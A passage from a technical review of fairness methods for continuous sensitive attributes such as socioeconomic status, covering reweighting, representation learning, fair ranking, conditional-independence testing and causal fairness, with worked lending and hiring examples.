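where n is the sample size in the smaller group. For 1,000 people the bound is 0.19, and for 200 it is 0.42. With 35 or fewer it is at least 1, which is no guarantee at all because two shares can never differ by more than 1. For exact incomes, the guarantee is therefore useless without binning. Ten equal bins of the example lender's applicants would bring back the cliffs, with scores dropping by 20 points at each boundary.

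The lender could instead estimate each distribution from applicants of similar status, as kernel estimation does for an average. Kong and colleagues use kernel weights to estimate whole distributions, though for a different repair. Suppose the lender has 2,000 applicants and compares each one with everyone within five percentiles of status on either side. Most applicants then have about 200 peers, so the margin of error on an applicant's rank is up to 7 percentage points.

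The repair is also biased at both ends of the scale. All the neighbours of the very poorest applicant are richer, and their scores average 555 instead of 550. A typical applicant at the bottom therefore gets 645 after the repair, and a typical applicant at the top gets 655. The error is small here, but it disadvantages the people the repair was meant to help.

The other difficulty is that the lender has to use SES in every decision. In this example the repaired score is the original score plus 100 − 200u, so an applicant who understates their status by ten percentiles gains 20 points. The repaired score also depends on how status is measured, which is disputed. Ana, the doctor with student debt, is at 85 on one SES index and 40 on the other. If we treat those values as percentiles and assume that scores follow the same pattern on both indices, she would lose 70 points under the first and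 gain 20 under the second.

### Repairing for one attribute after another

With several attributes, the same repair needs a score distribution for every combination of values, which again produces thousands of nearly empty cells. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) proposes repairing the scores for one discrete attribute at a time, so that each step uses only the groups of that attribute, such as men and women. The user can also set a separate target for each attribute, for example to remove the whole gap between the sexes but only half of the gap between education levels.

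Hu and colleagues state that the steps can be done in any order, and that the result is the same as a repair across all combinations. This is true if the attributes are independent and each adds a fixed number of points to the score. It is not true for correlated attributes, such as the components of SES.

Suppose a lender's score rises by 50 points for each standard deviation of income, education has no effect of its own, and income and education have a correlation of 0.6. If the lender repairs for income first, it removes the whole disparity, and the education step changes nothing. If it starts with education, it subtracts 30 points per standard deviation of education, because educated people tend to earn more and so have higher scores. The score still rises by 32 points per standard deviation of income, so the lender subtracts that too. Applicants at every income level now have the same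 average score, but the average falls by 19 points per standard deviation of education.

Hu and colleagues rely on a result about averaging the distributions of separate cells, but each step of the repair pools the cells that share a value of one attribute. In this example the lender could repeat both steps, and each further round would reduce the remaining disparity to 36% of its previous size.

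Repeating the repair for each attribute would not help with the lender that approves applicants only if their income and education are both above the median or both below it. Hu and colleagues define overall unfairness as the sum of the unfairness for each attribute. That sum is zero for this lender, so the repair would leave its decisions unchanged.

### Reweighting the data

A lender can also repair the training data by giving some records more weight than others. The established method for groups is called Reweighing. For each combination of a group a and an outcome y, the weight is

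P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y),

which is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were independent, divided by how common it really is. In the original two-group example, 250 applicants in the first group would repay and 750 would default, with the numbers reversed in the second. The weights are 2 for the rare combinations and 2/3 for the common ones, so each combination counts as 500 people and a model can no longer learn that the first group repays less often.

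A continuous attribute has no groups whose records can be counted, so *FairReweighing* replaces the three probabilities with estimated densities, which measure how crowded the data are around a given point. One version counts the records within a fixed radius, and the other adds up a smooth bump centred on each record. Both work for several attributes at once. The goal is equalized odds, in the general form that also covers numerical outcomes.

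The method comes with a proof that a model trained on the weighted data satisfies this criterion on those data. The proof assumes that, among people with the same outcome, all the other inputs are independent of the sensitive attribute. For SES, this would mean, for instance, that rich and poor borrowers who repay have similar savings and live in similar postcodes. This assumption makes the theorem nearly redundant, because a lender whose data met it could satisfy equalized odds by deleting the sensitive attribute. The case for using the method with proxies therefore depends on experiments.

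The first of these used simulated data about how high people can jump, so the true densities were known. Estimated densities worked almost as well as the true ones on this simple problem. When the attribute was gender, the two had a correlation of 0.99. When it was age, weights based on the estimated densities reduced the dependence from 0.124 to between 0.005 and 0.008, compared with 0.003 for weights based on the true densities.

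The Communities and Crime dataset is a harder test. With the percentage of Black residents as the attribute, measured dependence fell from 0.205 to 0.011 with the radius version and 0.013 with the smooth one. The share of variation in crime rates that the model explained fell from 63% to about 53%. Three earlier methods left dependence of 0.048 to 0.077, but none was designed for equalized odds. Their prediction errors are also identical to those in a test with two racial groups, which suggests both tests used the same two-group models.

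A further test protected the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents together:

| Weights | Variation explained | Dependence, Black | Dependence, white | Dependence, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.201 | 0.274 | 0.002 |
| Radius version | 53% | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| Smooth version | 49% | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

These reductions are substantial, though the linear measure can miss curved relationships. Rare combinations of outcome and SES are another concern for lenders. An outcome's weight at a given SES value is its overall frequency divided by its frequency at that value. If half of all applicants default but only 2% of the richest do, each rich defaulter gets a weight of 25, so a few unusual people can shape the whole model.

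*FairReweighing* also warns that equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If they reflect biased human decisions, a model can meet the criterion and still repeat the bias.

### Learning new inputs

Changing the inputs is a more thorough repair than changing their weights. In *fair representation learning*, a neural network called an encoder turns each person's record into a new list of numbers, the representation. With two groups, the encoder learns to give both groups the same distribution of representations while keeping the information useful for prediction. Any model trained on the representations then has little information for telling the groups apart.

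Kong and colleagues extended this to continuous attributes with a method called FREM. For each value of the attribute, they measure the distance between the distribution of representations at that value and the distribution in the whole population, then average these distances over people. They use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across a large class of smooth functions. They estimate each distribution with the kernel weights described above.

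Equal averages in the representations are not enough, because a later model can turn a difference in spread into a difference in average predictions. Kong and colleagues proved that for any later model in the smooth class, GDP cannot exceed their measure. A lender could therefore give the same representations to its loan, card and mortgage departments and have a limit on the unfairness of all three models. A model that responds twice as strongly to the representation has a limit twice as high. A hard approval cut-off is not smooth, so unless the measure is exactly zero, the limit applies to average scores and not to approval rates.

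The encoder uses only the non-sensitive inputs, so the lender needs applicants' SES for training but not for decisions. This is a practical advantage over the optimal-transport repair.

To show that binning was inadequate, Kong and colleagues repeatedly simulated samples of 100 people from a population whose true unfairness they could calculate. The binned estimates were clearly less accurate than the weighted ones and became more biased as the number of bins rose from two to four.

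They tested the method on Adult and two samples from the social network Pokec, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on Communities and Crime, with the percentage of Black residents. On Adult and Communities and Crime, FREM had the best trade-off between GDP and prediction error, ahead of an adversarial method and penalties based on GDP and maximal correlation. Methods for two groups, applied after splitting the attribute in two, could not reduce GDP on Adult below a certain level. Splitting the attribute into more bins helped only up to about ten bins on Adult and three on Communities and Crime.

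FREM beat the GDP penalty on GDP itself, even though the penalty targets that measure directly and constrains the model less. Kong and colleagues found that the penalty achieved a lower loss on the training data, and they attribute its worse results on new data to overfitting. On the Pokec data, where they saw no sign of overfitting, the two methods performed about equally well.

FREM did not show this advantage in a comparison by Störck and colleagues, where an older kernel method did better. They used the same network and the same FREM bandwidth for every dataset, whereas Kong and colleagues had selected the bandwidth on validation data, so part of the difference may come from tuning. FREM's main limitation for SES is that it handles only one continuous attribute. Kong and colleagues suggest that with several attributes, requiring similar distributions at every combination of values may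 be too strict.

### Removing directions from the data

*Null-space projection* removes information about the sensitive attribute without training an encoder. The analyst finds the direction in the data that best predicts the attribute, then removes each data point's component along it. Suppose a lender has two standardized inputs, savings and years at the current address, and SES rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6). An applicant at (1, 2) has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 along that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.8, 0.6) moves the applicant to (−0.6, 0.8), where that value is zero. The analyst then repeats the process with the next most predictive direction. The method was first developed for attributes with a few categories, and it finds each direction with a classifier, which requires groups. Replacing the classifier with a regression makes the method work for income or age.

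Straight directions capture only linear relationships. Störck and colleagues overcome this by working with a table of similarities between people, like the one in FairCOCCO. Such a table implicitly describes the data in a space with many more dimensions, where a curved relationship can become a straight one. They derived a formula that removes a direction by changing the table, so the analyst doesn't have to construct the larger space. Any prediction method based on similarities can use the new table, and the lender doesn't need a new applicant's SES to apply the same change.

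They predicted crime rates in the Communities and Crime dataset from data without the percentage of Black residents, and incomes and commuting times in Montana from data without age. They combined the projection with two standard prediction methods, and support vector regression worked better.

| Task | Result with support vector regression |
|---|---|
| Crime rates | Slightly better than the alternatives when the repair was weak; worse on maximal correlation when it was strong |
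| Incomes | Generally the best trade-off, especially on GDP |
| Commuting times | Considerably fairer; most other methods predicted no better than the average for everyone |

On the income task, removing straight directions improved fairness at first, but after a certain point, further rounds (up to 200) made predictions worse without improving fairness. The curved version, which uses the similarity table, kept improving fairness, although prediction error also rose.

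The method can remove several attributes at once. On the crime data, protecting the percentages of both Black and white residents gave a slightly better trade-off for the white percentage than protecting the Black percentage alone. This is an easy test because the two percentages are so closely related, whereas income, education and wealth overlap less.

Because the projection doesn't target any particular fairness measure, the analyst has to choose the number of rounds by checking the results. On the income task, the number reached 140 with the similarity table. Each round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people. An approximation can reduce that time, but the similarity table has to fit in memory. For 100,000 applicants, the table would have 10 billion entries and occupy about 80 gigabytes. Störck and colleagues chose Montana because it has relatively few records.

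### Ranking candidates

Employers often rank candidates and interview the first few. Fair-ranking methods usually reserve a minimum share of the top places for each group, so they need candidates to be divided into groups.

*Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Giuliani, Misino and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do without groups. Using school data from the Canary Islands, the researchers ranked students by mathematics score to find those at risk of dropping out. The sensitive attribute was an index of economic, social and cultural status, so this is one of the few studies that treat an individual's SES as continuous.

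The method adjusts students' scores in one of two ways and measures unfairness with Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI) in both. One version divides students into four status levels and reduces the scores at each level by a percentage set for that level, so the adjustment jumps at the boundaries between levels. The other multiplies each score by a smooth function of status whose average is 1. With the function 1.2 − 0.4u, for example, where u runs from 0 for the poorest student to 1 for the richest, the poorest student's score rises by 20% and the richest student's falls by 20%. Because schools rank each new batch of students, the method also keeps the adjustments from changing abruptly over time.

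GeDI is a questionable measure for this purpose because it depends on the scale of the scores. Reducing every score by 25%, which the first version allows, lowers first-order GeDI by 25% without changing the ranking. The purpose of the ranking also matters, because if the students at the bottom receive extra help, raising poor students' scores could deprive them of it.

Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, measure fairness on the ranking itself. Take every pair of candidates and count how often the richer one ranks higher and how often the poorer one does. The difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs, is the *Kendall correlation* τ between rank and status. Their measure is

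φ = 1 − |τ|,

which is 1 when richer and poorer candidates come out ahead equally often, and 0 when the ranking follows status perfectly in either direction. It uses only the order of candidates' status, so it doesn't matter whether the employer records income in dollars or as a percentile. Ferrara and colleagues call the criterion *Continuous Pairwise Parity*.

To reach a required level of φ, the algorithm starts from the ranking by score and swaps neighbours. If richer candidates are ahead too often, it considers only neighbours of whom the richer ranks higher, and swaps the two with the smallest difference in score. Suppose five candidates have scores of 92, 89, 85, 84 and 78, and their SES percentiles are 90, 70, 80, 30 and 20. The table identifies the candidates by percentile:

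| Swap | Score difference | Ranking, best first | Pairs with the richer candidate ahead | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90, 70, 80, 30, 20 | 9 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 80 and 30 | 1 | 90, 70, 30, 80, 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 90 and 70 | 3 | 70, 90, 30, 80, 20 | 7 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 80 and 20 | 7 | 70, 90, 30, 20, 80 | 6 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 30 and 20 | 6 | 70, 90, 20, 30, 80 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 |

The final ranking is perfectly fair by this measure, but an employer that interviews only the top two will still see the candidates at the 70th and 90th percentiles. The order 30, 70, 90, 80, 20 also has a φ of 1 and the same total cost of 17 points, and it puts a poorer candidate first. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the measure guarantees neither proportional representation at the top nor equal visibility.

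They proved that if every reversed pair counts equally, no ranking that meets the fairness requirement reverses fewer pairs than theirs. This follows because swapping two neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair, so each swap is the smallest possible step towards meeting the requirement.

When reversals carry a larger penalty for larger differences in score, as in the example, the algorithm is not always optimal. Ferrara and colleagues conjecture that for evenly spaced scores, its total penalty is always less than twice the minimum. They proved this only for complete fairness in rankings that follow status perfectly and whose length is a power of two, where the penalty approaches 1.21 times the minimum for long lists. In a search of 699,282 cases with up to nine candidates, the worst result was 1.46 times the minimum. Across 542 larger cases with up to 100 candidates, it was 1.31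 times.

They tested the algorithm on four datasets, none of which concerns hiring:

| Data | Ranked by | Sensitive attribute | φ before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predicted risk of reoffending | Age | 0.72 |
| German Credit | Loan amount | Age | 0.98 |
| Law School | Admission test score | Undergraduate grades | 0.85 |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Poverty rate | 0.56 |

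The last row is the closest to SES, though it ranks communities rather than people. A φ of 0.56 means that one kind of community, poorer or richer, ranks higher in 72% of pairs. Making this ranking completely fair takes about 440,000 swaps, which is feasible because each swap needs very little computation.

On all four datasets, the algorithm reached the same fairness at a lower cost than methods that first divided the attribute into two to ten groups. Its cost was also lower than that of repairing the scores and then sorting by them. The comparison favours the new algorithm because the fairness measure and the cost are the ones it was designed for, whereas the existing methods were designed to secure places near the top for each group.

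Ferrara and colleagues also used a quality measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for the original order. At the fairness level of the best competing method, their rankings scored at least 0.98, and a variant designed for this measure scored 1.00 on the top ten places. This is a mixed result for hiring, because if the top ten have almost the same scores as before, much of the reordering may be further down, among candidates the employer would never interview.

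The measure also detects only a tendency for rank to rise or fall with status. An employer that put middle-class candidates in the middle of the list and filled both ends with a mixture of rich and poor could have a φ of 1. On the three datasets that were clearly unfair at the start, the repair also reduced distance correlation, which does detect such patterns, but it might not do so on other data. The algorithm handles only one attribute and one ranking at a time, so an employer concerned with income, education and parental background would first have to combine them into an index.

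## What if income or education is itself a legitimate reason for the decision?

The repairs described so far are designed to remove any link between decisions and SES. A lender can object that income is evidence of ability to repay, and an employer that education is evidence of skill. A *legitimate factor* is a variable that a decision-maker is considered entitled to use. Income and education are legitimate factors on this view, but they are also components of SES, so the lender is supposed to ignore the same income data it needs to assess repayment.

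### What parity and deletion each lose

Suppose a lender measures three things in standard deviations from the average: the wealth of an applicant's parents (A), the applicant's education (E) and the applicant's income (I). Wealthier parents raise both education and income, and education raises income:

E = 0.5A + other causes

I = 0.3A + 0.6E + other causes

The other causes are unrelated to parental wealth and to each other. The lender's score for ability to repay is

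score = 0.1A + 0.2E + 0.4I.

In this example, whose coefficients are invented, the score rises on average by 0.44 for each standard deviation of parental wealth. Demographic parity would require that figure to be zero. Parental wealth accounts for 49% of the variation in the score, so enforcing parity would remove about half of the differences the lender sees between applicants. If the sensitive attribute is the whole SES vector, a score computed only from A, E and I can be independent of all three only if it is the same for everybody.

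Deleting variables has the opposite fault, because it leaves much of the disparity in place. If the lender drops parental wealth and refits the score to education and income, their weights rise to 0.21 and 0.45 because they now act as proxies for the missing variable. The score still rises by 0.38 per standard deviation of parental wealth. If the lender also drops income, its strongest evidence of ability to repay, education partly replaces it and the score still rises by 0.28, almost two thirds of the original disparity.

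American credit scores are a real case of deletion, because credit bureaus are not allowed to use income, race, age or address in them. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. The average score was 630 for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income and 740 for those whose parents were in the top fifth.

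### Parity among people with equal legitimate factors

A compromise is to require parity only among people who are equal on the legitimate factor, L:

Ŷ ⊥ A | L.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income ones, regardless of their parents' wealth. If 70% of applicants from rich families have high incomes, compared with 30% of those from poor families, the lender approves 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. The whole 24-point gap is fair under *conditional parity*, which only requires equal approval rates for rich and poor families within each income group.

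Whether a model passes then depends on the choice of L. If the lender declares all of its model's inputs legitimate, any model passes, because applicants with identical inputs always get identical scores. Income also can't be both the legitimate factor and the sensitive attribute, since people with the same income don't differ in income. The lender has to remove income from the sensitive attribute or condition on something narrower, such as the share of income that repayments would take. By that measure, an applicant who earns $2,000 a month and would repay $200 is equal to one who earns $6,000 and would repay $600. But the first would have $1,800 left for rent and food and the second $5,400, so the ratio may not reflect ability to repay. An employer faces a similar choice between accepting a degree as legitimate and accepting only a work-sample test, which measures skill more directly and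 doesn't require applicants to have paid for university.

Equalized odds avoids some of this argument because it conditions on the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid, but it doesn't make income a legitimate factor. Suppose a lender knows only its applicants' incomes and wants equalized odds with respect to income. Its score must then be unrelated to income among people who repay, so every repayer must get the same score. A lender that also has payment histories can use them, but it must cancel any advantage that richer repayers have over poorer ones. The outcome may also be a poor standard. For example, a manager's performance ratings might favour graduates for reasons unrelated to their work. *FairReweighing* raised this risk for outcomes based on human decisions.

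### The limits of testing

An auditor who wants to check conditional parity needs a statistical test that rarely raises a false alarm, usually in no more than 5% of cases. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful test exists if the conditioning variable is continuous and the auditor assumes nothing else about the data. A test that keeps false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging 5% of lenders at random. This is true for any sample size, however large the violation.

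To see why, imagine a lender that favours applicants with wealthy parents over others with the same income. In a sample of 2,000 applicants, no two have exactly the same income. Now imagine a second population in which the far decimal places of each person's income encode their parents' wealth. Exact income there determines parental wealth, so parental wealth adds no information once income is known, and conditional parity holds. Samples from the two populations can look almost identical, so a test that rarely reports a violation in the second can't reliably detect the violation in the first. The second population is unrealistic, but an auditor can't rule it out without making assumptions.

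No such problem arises for demographic parity, because the auditor can shuffle the SES values among applicants many times and see whether the real data show more dependence than the shuffled data. The same method works for a conditioning variable with a few values, if the auditor shuffles within each value. The theorem therefore applies to some fairness criteria and not to others:

| Criterion | Conditioning variable | Does the theorem apply? |
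|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | None | No |
| Equalized odds for default | Repaid or defaulted | No |
| Equalized odds for the amount lost | Continuous | Yes |
| Parity among people with equal incomes | Continuous | Yes |

The result depends on the legitimate factor being continuous, whether or not the sensitive attribute is. Shah and Peters note that it still holds when the other two variables are discrete, so it also applies to an auditor who compares men and women with equal incomes.

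Grouping income into bands makes a test possible, but the test then compares applicants with similar incomes rather than equal ones. Suppose a lender's approval rate depends only on income and rises linearly from 40% at $40,000 to 60% at $60,000. Within that band, applicants from poor families earn $47,000 on average and those from rich families earn $53,000. The lender therefore approves 47% of the first group and 53% of the second. With about 530 applicants in each group, an auditor would report a statistically significant violation even though family background has no effect on approval at a given income.

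Shah and Peters recommend a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. The auditor predicts both the score and parental wealth from income, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. In the linear example their correlation is 0.57, so the test would easily detect the violation. The false alarm rate is reliable in large samples if the auditor estimates the average score and average parental wealth at each income accurately enough that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of applicants. With 10,000 applicants, mean squared errors well below 0.01 for each estimate would be enough.

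The test can miss a lender that favours applicants with wealthy parents among low earners and penalizes them equally among high earners, because the two effects cancel. Checking whether the errors in predicting scores and parental wealth from income are fully independent would catch more patterns, but it can also flag a fair lender. If scores and parental wealth both vary more among people with high incomes, both errors tend to be larger for those people, so the errors are related even though scores and parental wealth are independent at any given income.

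*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists other assumptions that can make testing possible. Two of them are that we have a good estimate of how the sensitive attribute is distributed at each value of the legitimate factor, and that this distribution changes smoothly as the factor changes. Smoothness is plausible for lending, since people who earn $48,000 and people who earn $48,500 probably have similar parents.

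### Following the paths

Causal criteria start from how SES came to influence the score. In the linear example, parental wealth reaches the score by four paths, and the effect along each is the product of its coefficients:

| Path from parental wealth to the score | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Through education only | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Through income only | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
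| Through education, then income | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| All paths | | 0.44 |

Income carries 0.24 of the total, and half of that also passes through education. A lender might say that a high salary makes repayment easier whatever its origin. A critic might reply that the salary came from a degree that wealthy parents paid for, so the lender is indirectly rewarding the parents' wealth. Both can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which paths are acceptable.

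Each view leads to a different score. Here the weights on education and income stay at 0.2 and 0.4, and only the weight on parental wealth changes:

| What the lender may use | Permitted effect | Weight on parental wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No influence of parental wealth | 0 | −0.34 |
| Only the income path that bypasses education | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| Both income paths | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Education and income | 0.34 | 0 |
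| Everything | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Under the first three views, the lender has to ask about parental wealth and deduct points for it. Deleting the variable and leaving the other weights unchanged is right only under the fourth view.

Conditional parity gives a different answer from the path analysis. Parental wealth has an effect of 0.20 on the score through paths that bypass income, but among people with the same income, the score rises by only 0.12 per standard deviation of parental wealth. People from poor families who reach a given income tend to be unusually well educated for their background, so at that income, education hardly rises with parental wealth. Comparing people with equal incomes therefore misses most of the effect that passes through education, and an auditor who did so would underestimate the influence that the third view forbids.

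### Fairness by derivatives

Earlier causal criteria usually compared two values of an attribute, such as male and female. With 100 income levels, there are 4,950 pairs to compare along every causal path. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with derivatives, which measure how much one variable responds to a tiny change in another. The method starts from a diagram of causes whose paths are divided into allowed and not allowed.

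A model is fair by their definition if it meets two conditions. Along every forbidden path, the product of the derivatives must be zero for everyone. Along every allowed path, each derivative must match the real derivative, so that income raises the predicted chance of repayment exactly as much as it raises the average actual chance. The second condition stops the lender from discarding legitimate information or using a legitimate factor as a stand-in for a forbidden one.

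The two conditions can conflict. Let Y be the outcome, x a sensitive attribute whose direct effect is not allowed and w a legitimate factor. Edström and colleagues proved that a fair model exists if and only if

∂²E[Y | causes of Y] / ∂w∂x = 0,

which means that the effect of w on the average outcome must not depend on x. The linear example meets this condition. But suppose wealthy parents rescue their children after a job loss, so that income matters less for those children's repayment. A model that gives income its true effect then needs to know about the parents, and a model that ignores the parents gets income's effect wrong for somebody. Edström and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a strong assumption. When it fails, the lender has to choose how much of each requirement to give up.

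Their method, *fair tuning*, trains an ordinary neural network and then adjusts it with two penalties, one on forbidden derivatives and one on changes to the allowed ones. They tested it on simulated data in which the sensitive attribute had a direct effect of −1 and two legitimate factors had effects of 1 each. With a strong penalty on the forbidden derivative alone, the direct effect disappeared, but the weights on the legitimate factors fell to about 0.5 because the network used them as proxies. With both penalties, fair tuning came close to meeting both conditions. In a second simulation, the three variables multiplied each other's effects, so no fair model existed. Heavier penalties reduced the forbidden influence but did not bring the legitimate effects closer to their true values.

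Edström and colleagues also predicted reoffending on the COMPAS data. They forbade direct effects of age, race and sex but allowed effects through prior offences and the severity of the charge. Fair tuning preserved the allowed effects much better than the alternative methods did, removed slightly less of the forbidden effects, and predicted about as well as most of the alternatives. Its advantage on the allowed effects is expected, because they measured those effects against the original network, which fair tuning is designed to imitate. The result also depends on treating prior offences as legitimate. If the police record more offences in some neighbourhoods than in others, using prior offences could carry that disparity into the predictions.

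### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their sensitive attribute had been different and everything it affects had changed accordingly. In the linear example, an applicant with average education and income whose parents' wealth is one standard deviation below average has a score of −0.1. If the parents' wealth had been one standard deviation above average and the other causes in the applicant's life had stayed the same, education would have been 1.0, income 1.2 and the score 0.78. The lender's score is therefore not counterfactually fair. A counterfactually fair score would give parental wealth a weight of −0.34, the same as under the view that none of its influence is permissible.

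Real data don't include the equations, so an analyst must estimate what each person would have been like had the attribute been different. In *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) present what they believe is the first method for doing this with a continuous attribute. They assume that the attribute and a set of hidden traits together cause everything else, and that the hidden traits are independent of the attribute. One neural network estimates these traits from a person's data. A second reconstructs the data from the traits and the attribute, while an adversary is trained to predict the attribute from the traits alone. Training the first network to make those predictions inaccurate removes the need to compare every possible value of the attribute.

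The analyst then changes the attribute, generates the person's alternative data, and penalizes the model for the squared difference between the two predictions. In the most effective version, another network searches for the values of the attribute at which this difference is largest. The table shows that version, with the results before and after the penalty:

| Data and sensitive attribute | Squared prediction error | Estimated counterfactual difference |
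|---|---|---|
| Census tracts, percentage of women | 0.274 → 0.290 | 0.0615 → 0.0008 |
| Motor insurance, driver's age | 0.938 → 0.940 | 0.0285 → 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime, an ethnic group's share | 0.412 → 0.445 | 0.7412 → 0.0076 |
| Simulated car insurance, policyholder's age | 0.454 → 0.568 | 0.2490 → 0.0013 |

These reductions appear nearly complete when measured with alternative people generated by the method's own networks. Only the simulation had true counterfactuals for comparison. Measured with those, the difference fell from 1.12 to 0.20. This is a large improvement, but the remaining difference was about 150 times the estimate of 0.0013.

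The small loss of accuracy is another reason for caution. If the hidden traits are independent of the attribute, a model that depends only on them also satisfies demographic parity. When the same researchers used maximal correlation to pursue demographic parity on the census data, squared error almost doubled. The much smaller increase here suggests that some dependence remained, and the estimated traits did have a maximal correlation with the attribute of 0.31 on the census data and 0.53 on Communities and Crime.

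In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) connect counterfactual fairness to conditional parity. They consider a student who belongs to one of a few groups and whose hidden ability affects coursework. They assume that ability is independent of group and can be recovered from the data. If chance events such as a distracting neighbour may turn out differently in the counterfactual, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when students of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group.

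Because ability is continuous, they divide it into intervals and apply the optimal-transport repair within each. They also assume that the distribution of predictions changes smoothly with ability. Shah and Peters's theorem implies that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method doesn't yet cover a continuous sensitive attribute. Independence is also a demanding assumption for SES, because in lending it would mean that growing up poor has no effect on the trait that makes someone a reliable borrower.

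### What would change if someone's SES changed?

All causal criteria face the objection that "changing a person's SES" does not describe one definite event. In the linear example, wealth that arrives before a child starts school can act through all four paths, for a total effect of 0.44. The same amount inherited after graduation can't affect education, so if its direct effects on income and on the score are unchanged, the total is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. The question "what would this applicant's score be if their family were richer?" therefore has no single answer, because the effect depends on when the wealth arrives.

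Moving a child to a better-off area and giving cash to an adult both count as raising SES, but evidence on repayment suggests that they affect a credit record very differently. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved to the same places at different ages. They estimate that childhood exposure explains at least 52% of the differences in delinquency, or serious late payment, between people from different home towns. Adult income accounts for at most 10% of this effect. In an earlier study they cite, giving adults $1,000 a month for three years did not significantly change their delinquencies.

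One reply is to specify the intervention precisely, such as an extra $50,000 of parental wealth at birth. The counterfactual then has a definite meaning, although someone still has to justify choosing that intervention over a later inheritance. Another reply limits the question to the model. An auditor can change the entry for parental wealth in a lender's software and see how the score changes, without any theory of how people become rich. This test measures the direct effect of parental wealth on the score, but not how much of an applicant's income is due to their parents.

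Derivatives address part of the objection, because they concern small changes and don't require the analyst to imagine a poor applicant's life as a rich person. But they don't specify whether the extra dollar comes from wages, benefits or a gift. Edström and colleagues also allow the analyst to mark the links among the other variables as mere associations, so a lender that wants to forbid only the direct influence of parental wealth doesn't have to explain why wealth and education are associated. If it wants to forbid the path through education, it needs a causal account of education, and probably a different one for each component of SES.

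### Noisier scores for low-income borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that lenders' data are not equally informative about rich and poor applicants, although the argument so far has assumed that they are. They matched credit records for 50 million Americans with information on income and mortgages. They included rejected mortgage applicants by looking at whether these people defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

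The score's AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, was 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income than for everyone else. To test whether the gap arose because the scoring model was built mainly for richer borrowers, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. Training separate models for low-income applicants or giving their records extra weight did not meaningfully change the gap.

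Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap. Low-income applicants more often had short files and past defaults, and the AUC was lower in both cases. It was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people with a past severe default, compared with 0.82 for people with no default on record. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may be one reason. Adding payday loans to the data did not help.

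They then estimated a model of mortgage lending to see how approvals would change if scores were equally precise for everyone. In the model, the approval rate rose by 8 percentage points for racial and ethnic minority applicants, closing about half the gap with other applicants. It rose by only 0.8 points for low-income applicants, who started more than 15 points behind. One reason is that better information also reveals risky applicants whom lenders would otherwise have approved. The estimate for low-income applicants is also less certain, because the natural experiment behind it was weaker for them.

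Better modelling may still help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. This only partly conflicts with Blattner and Nelson's view that advanced prediction methods can't solve the problem. A new model can be more accurate for poor borrowers than the old one was and still be less accurate for them than for rich borrowers.

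Bakker and colleagues found a different error: scores understate risk for people from poor families. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 54% of those whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within four years, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. Yet Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that among people with no late payments before or after being scored, those from disadvantaged groups get lower scores. If a lender raised poor applicants' scores to correct this, the scores would understate their risk even more, which is again the conflict between calibration and equalized odds.

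These data also cast doubt on the idea that income justifies class differences in credit. By age 30, 62% of people from the poorest fifth of families had a serious delinquency on record, compared with 20% from the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues estimate that people's own income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of such gaps. The parent's credit score alone explains about a third. A lender that cares only about prediction would therefore want to know an applicant's parents' credit history, even after checking the applicant's income. That history would help predict repayment, but using it would penalize people for their parents' debts.

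### What a fairness constraint can repair

Suppose 1,000 applicants have thick credit files and 1,000, mostly poorer, have thin ones. In both groups, half are good risks with a 95% chance of repaying and half are poor risks with a 55% chance. The lender profits only if the chance is above 82%. Thick files identify the good risks perfectly, so the lender approves those 500 people. Thin files reveal nothing, so every thin-file applicant gets the average chance, 75%, and the lender rejects them all. It could respond in several ways:

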